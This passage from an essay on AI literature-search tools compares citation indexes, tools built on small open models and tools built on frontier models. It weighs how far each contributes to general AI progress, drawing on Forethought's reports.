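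Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) discusses the risk of speeding up AI. Forethought expects a negotiation tool, for example, to have very little effect on general progress. It might attract investment to AI, but it would also draw talented people away from more central work. Tools that automate research are a harder case, because advances in one field may help automate another. For these, Forethought recommends weighing the benefit of having the tool earlier against that of giving the world more time to prepare for advanced AI. Literature tools belong in this group, although searching for papers is a much smaller step towards automated research than running experiments.

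Work on today's tools could also soon be obsolete. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that, as AI takes over more research and development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong reasoning tools quickly. This would reduce the long-term benefit of building them now. An index of papers or an agreement with publishers might keep its value longer, since a better model can use the same documents.

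### An index, a small model and a frontier model

Literature tools differ in how closely they are tied to the development of general AI.

| | Citation index | Tool with a small open model | Tool with a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Semantic Scholar's citation graph | DR Tulu | Elicit with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Does the toolmaker train a text-writing model? | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
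| Does it pay a frontier developer? | No | Only for help with training | For every question |
| What could it add to general AI? | Faster access to AI papers | Training methods and data | Revenue, and possibly usage data |
| Does it improve when frontier models do? | No | Only after new training | Yes, when the maker switches models |

A citation index has the least connection to general capabilities, because it needs no model that writes text and works the same however capable such models become. A tool with a small open model brings in little money for frontier developers, but its makers may publish training methods that others can use to build stronger models. A tool with a frontier model may contribute no new methods, but it depends on progress in general capabilities that some of its users may want to slow down.

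These distinctions apply to each tool as its makers built it, but other people can combine the parts. Elicit and Consensus connect language models to Semantic Scholar's data, and DR Tulu searches papers through Semantic Scholar's full-text service. The makers of an open index can avoid training or paying for a frontier model, but they have little control over which models other people connect to it.
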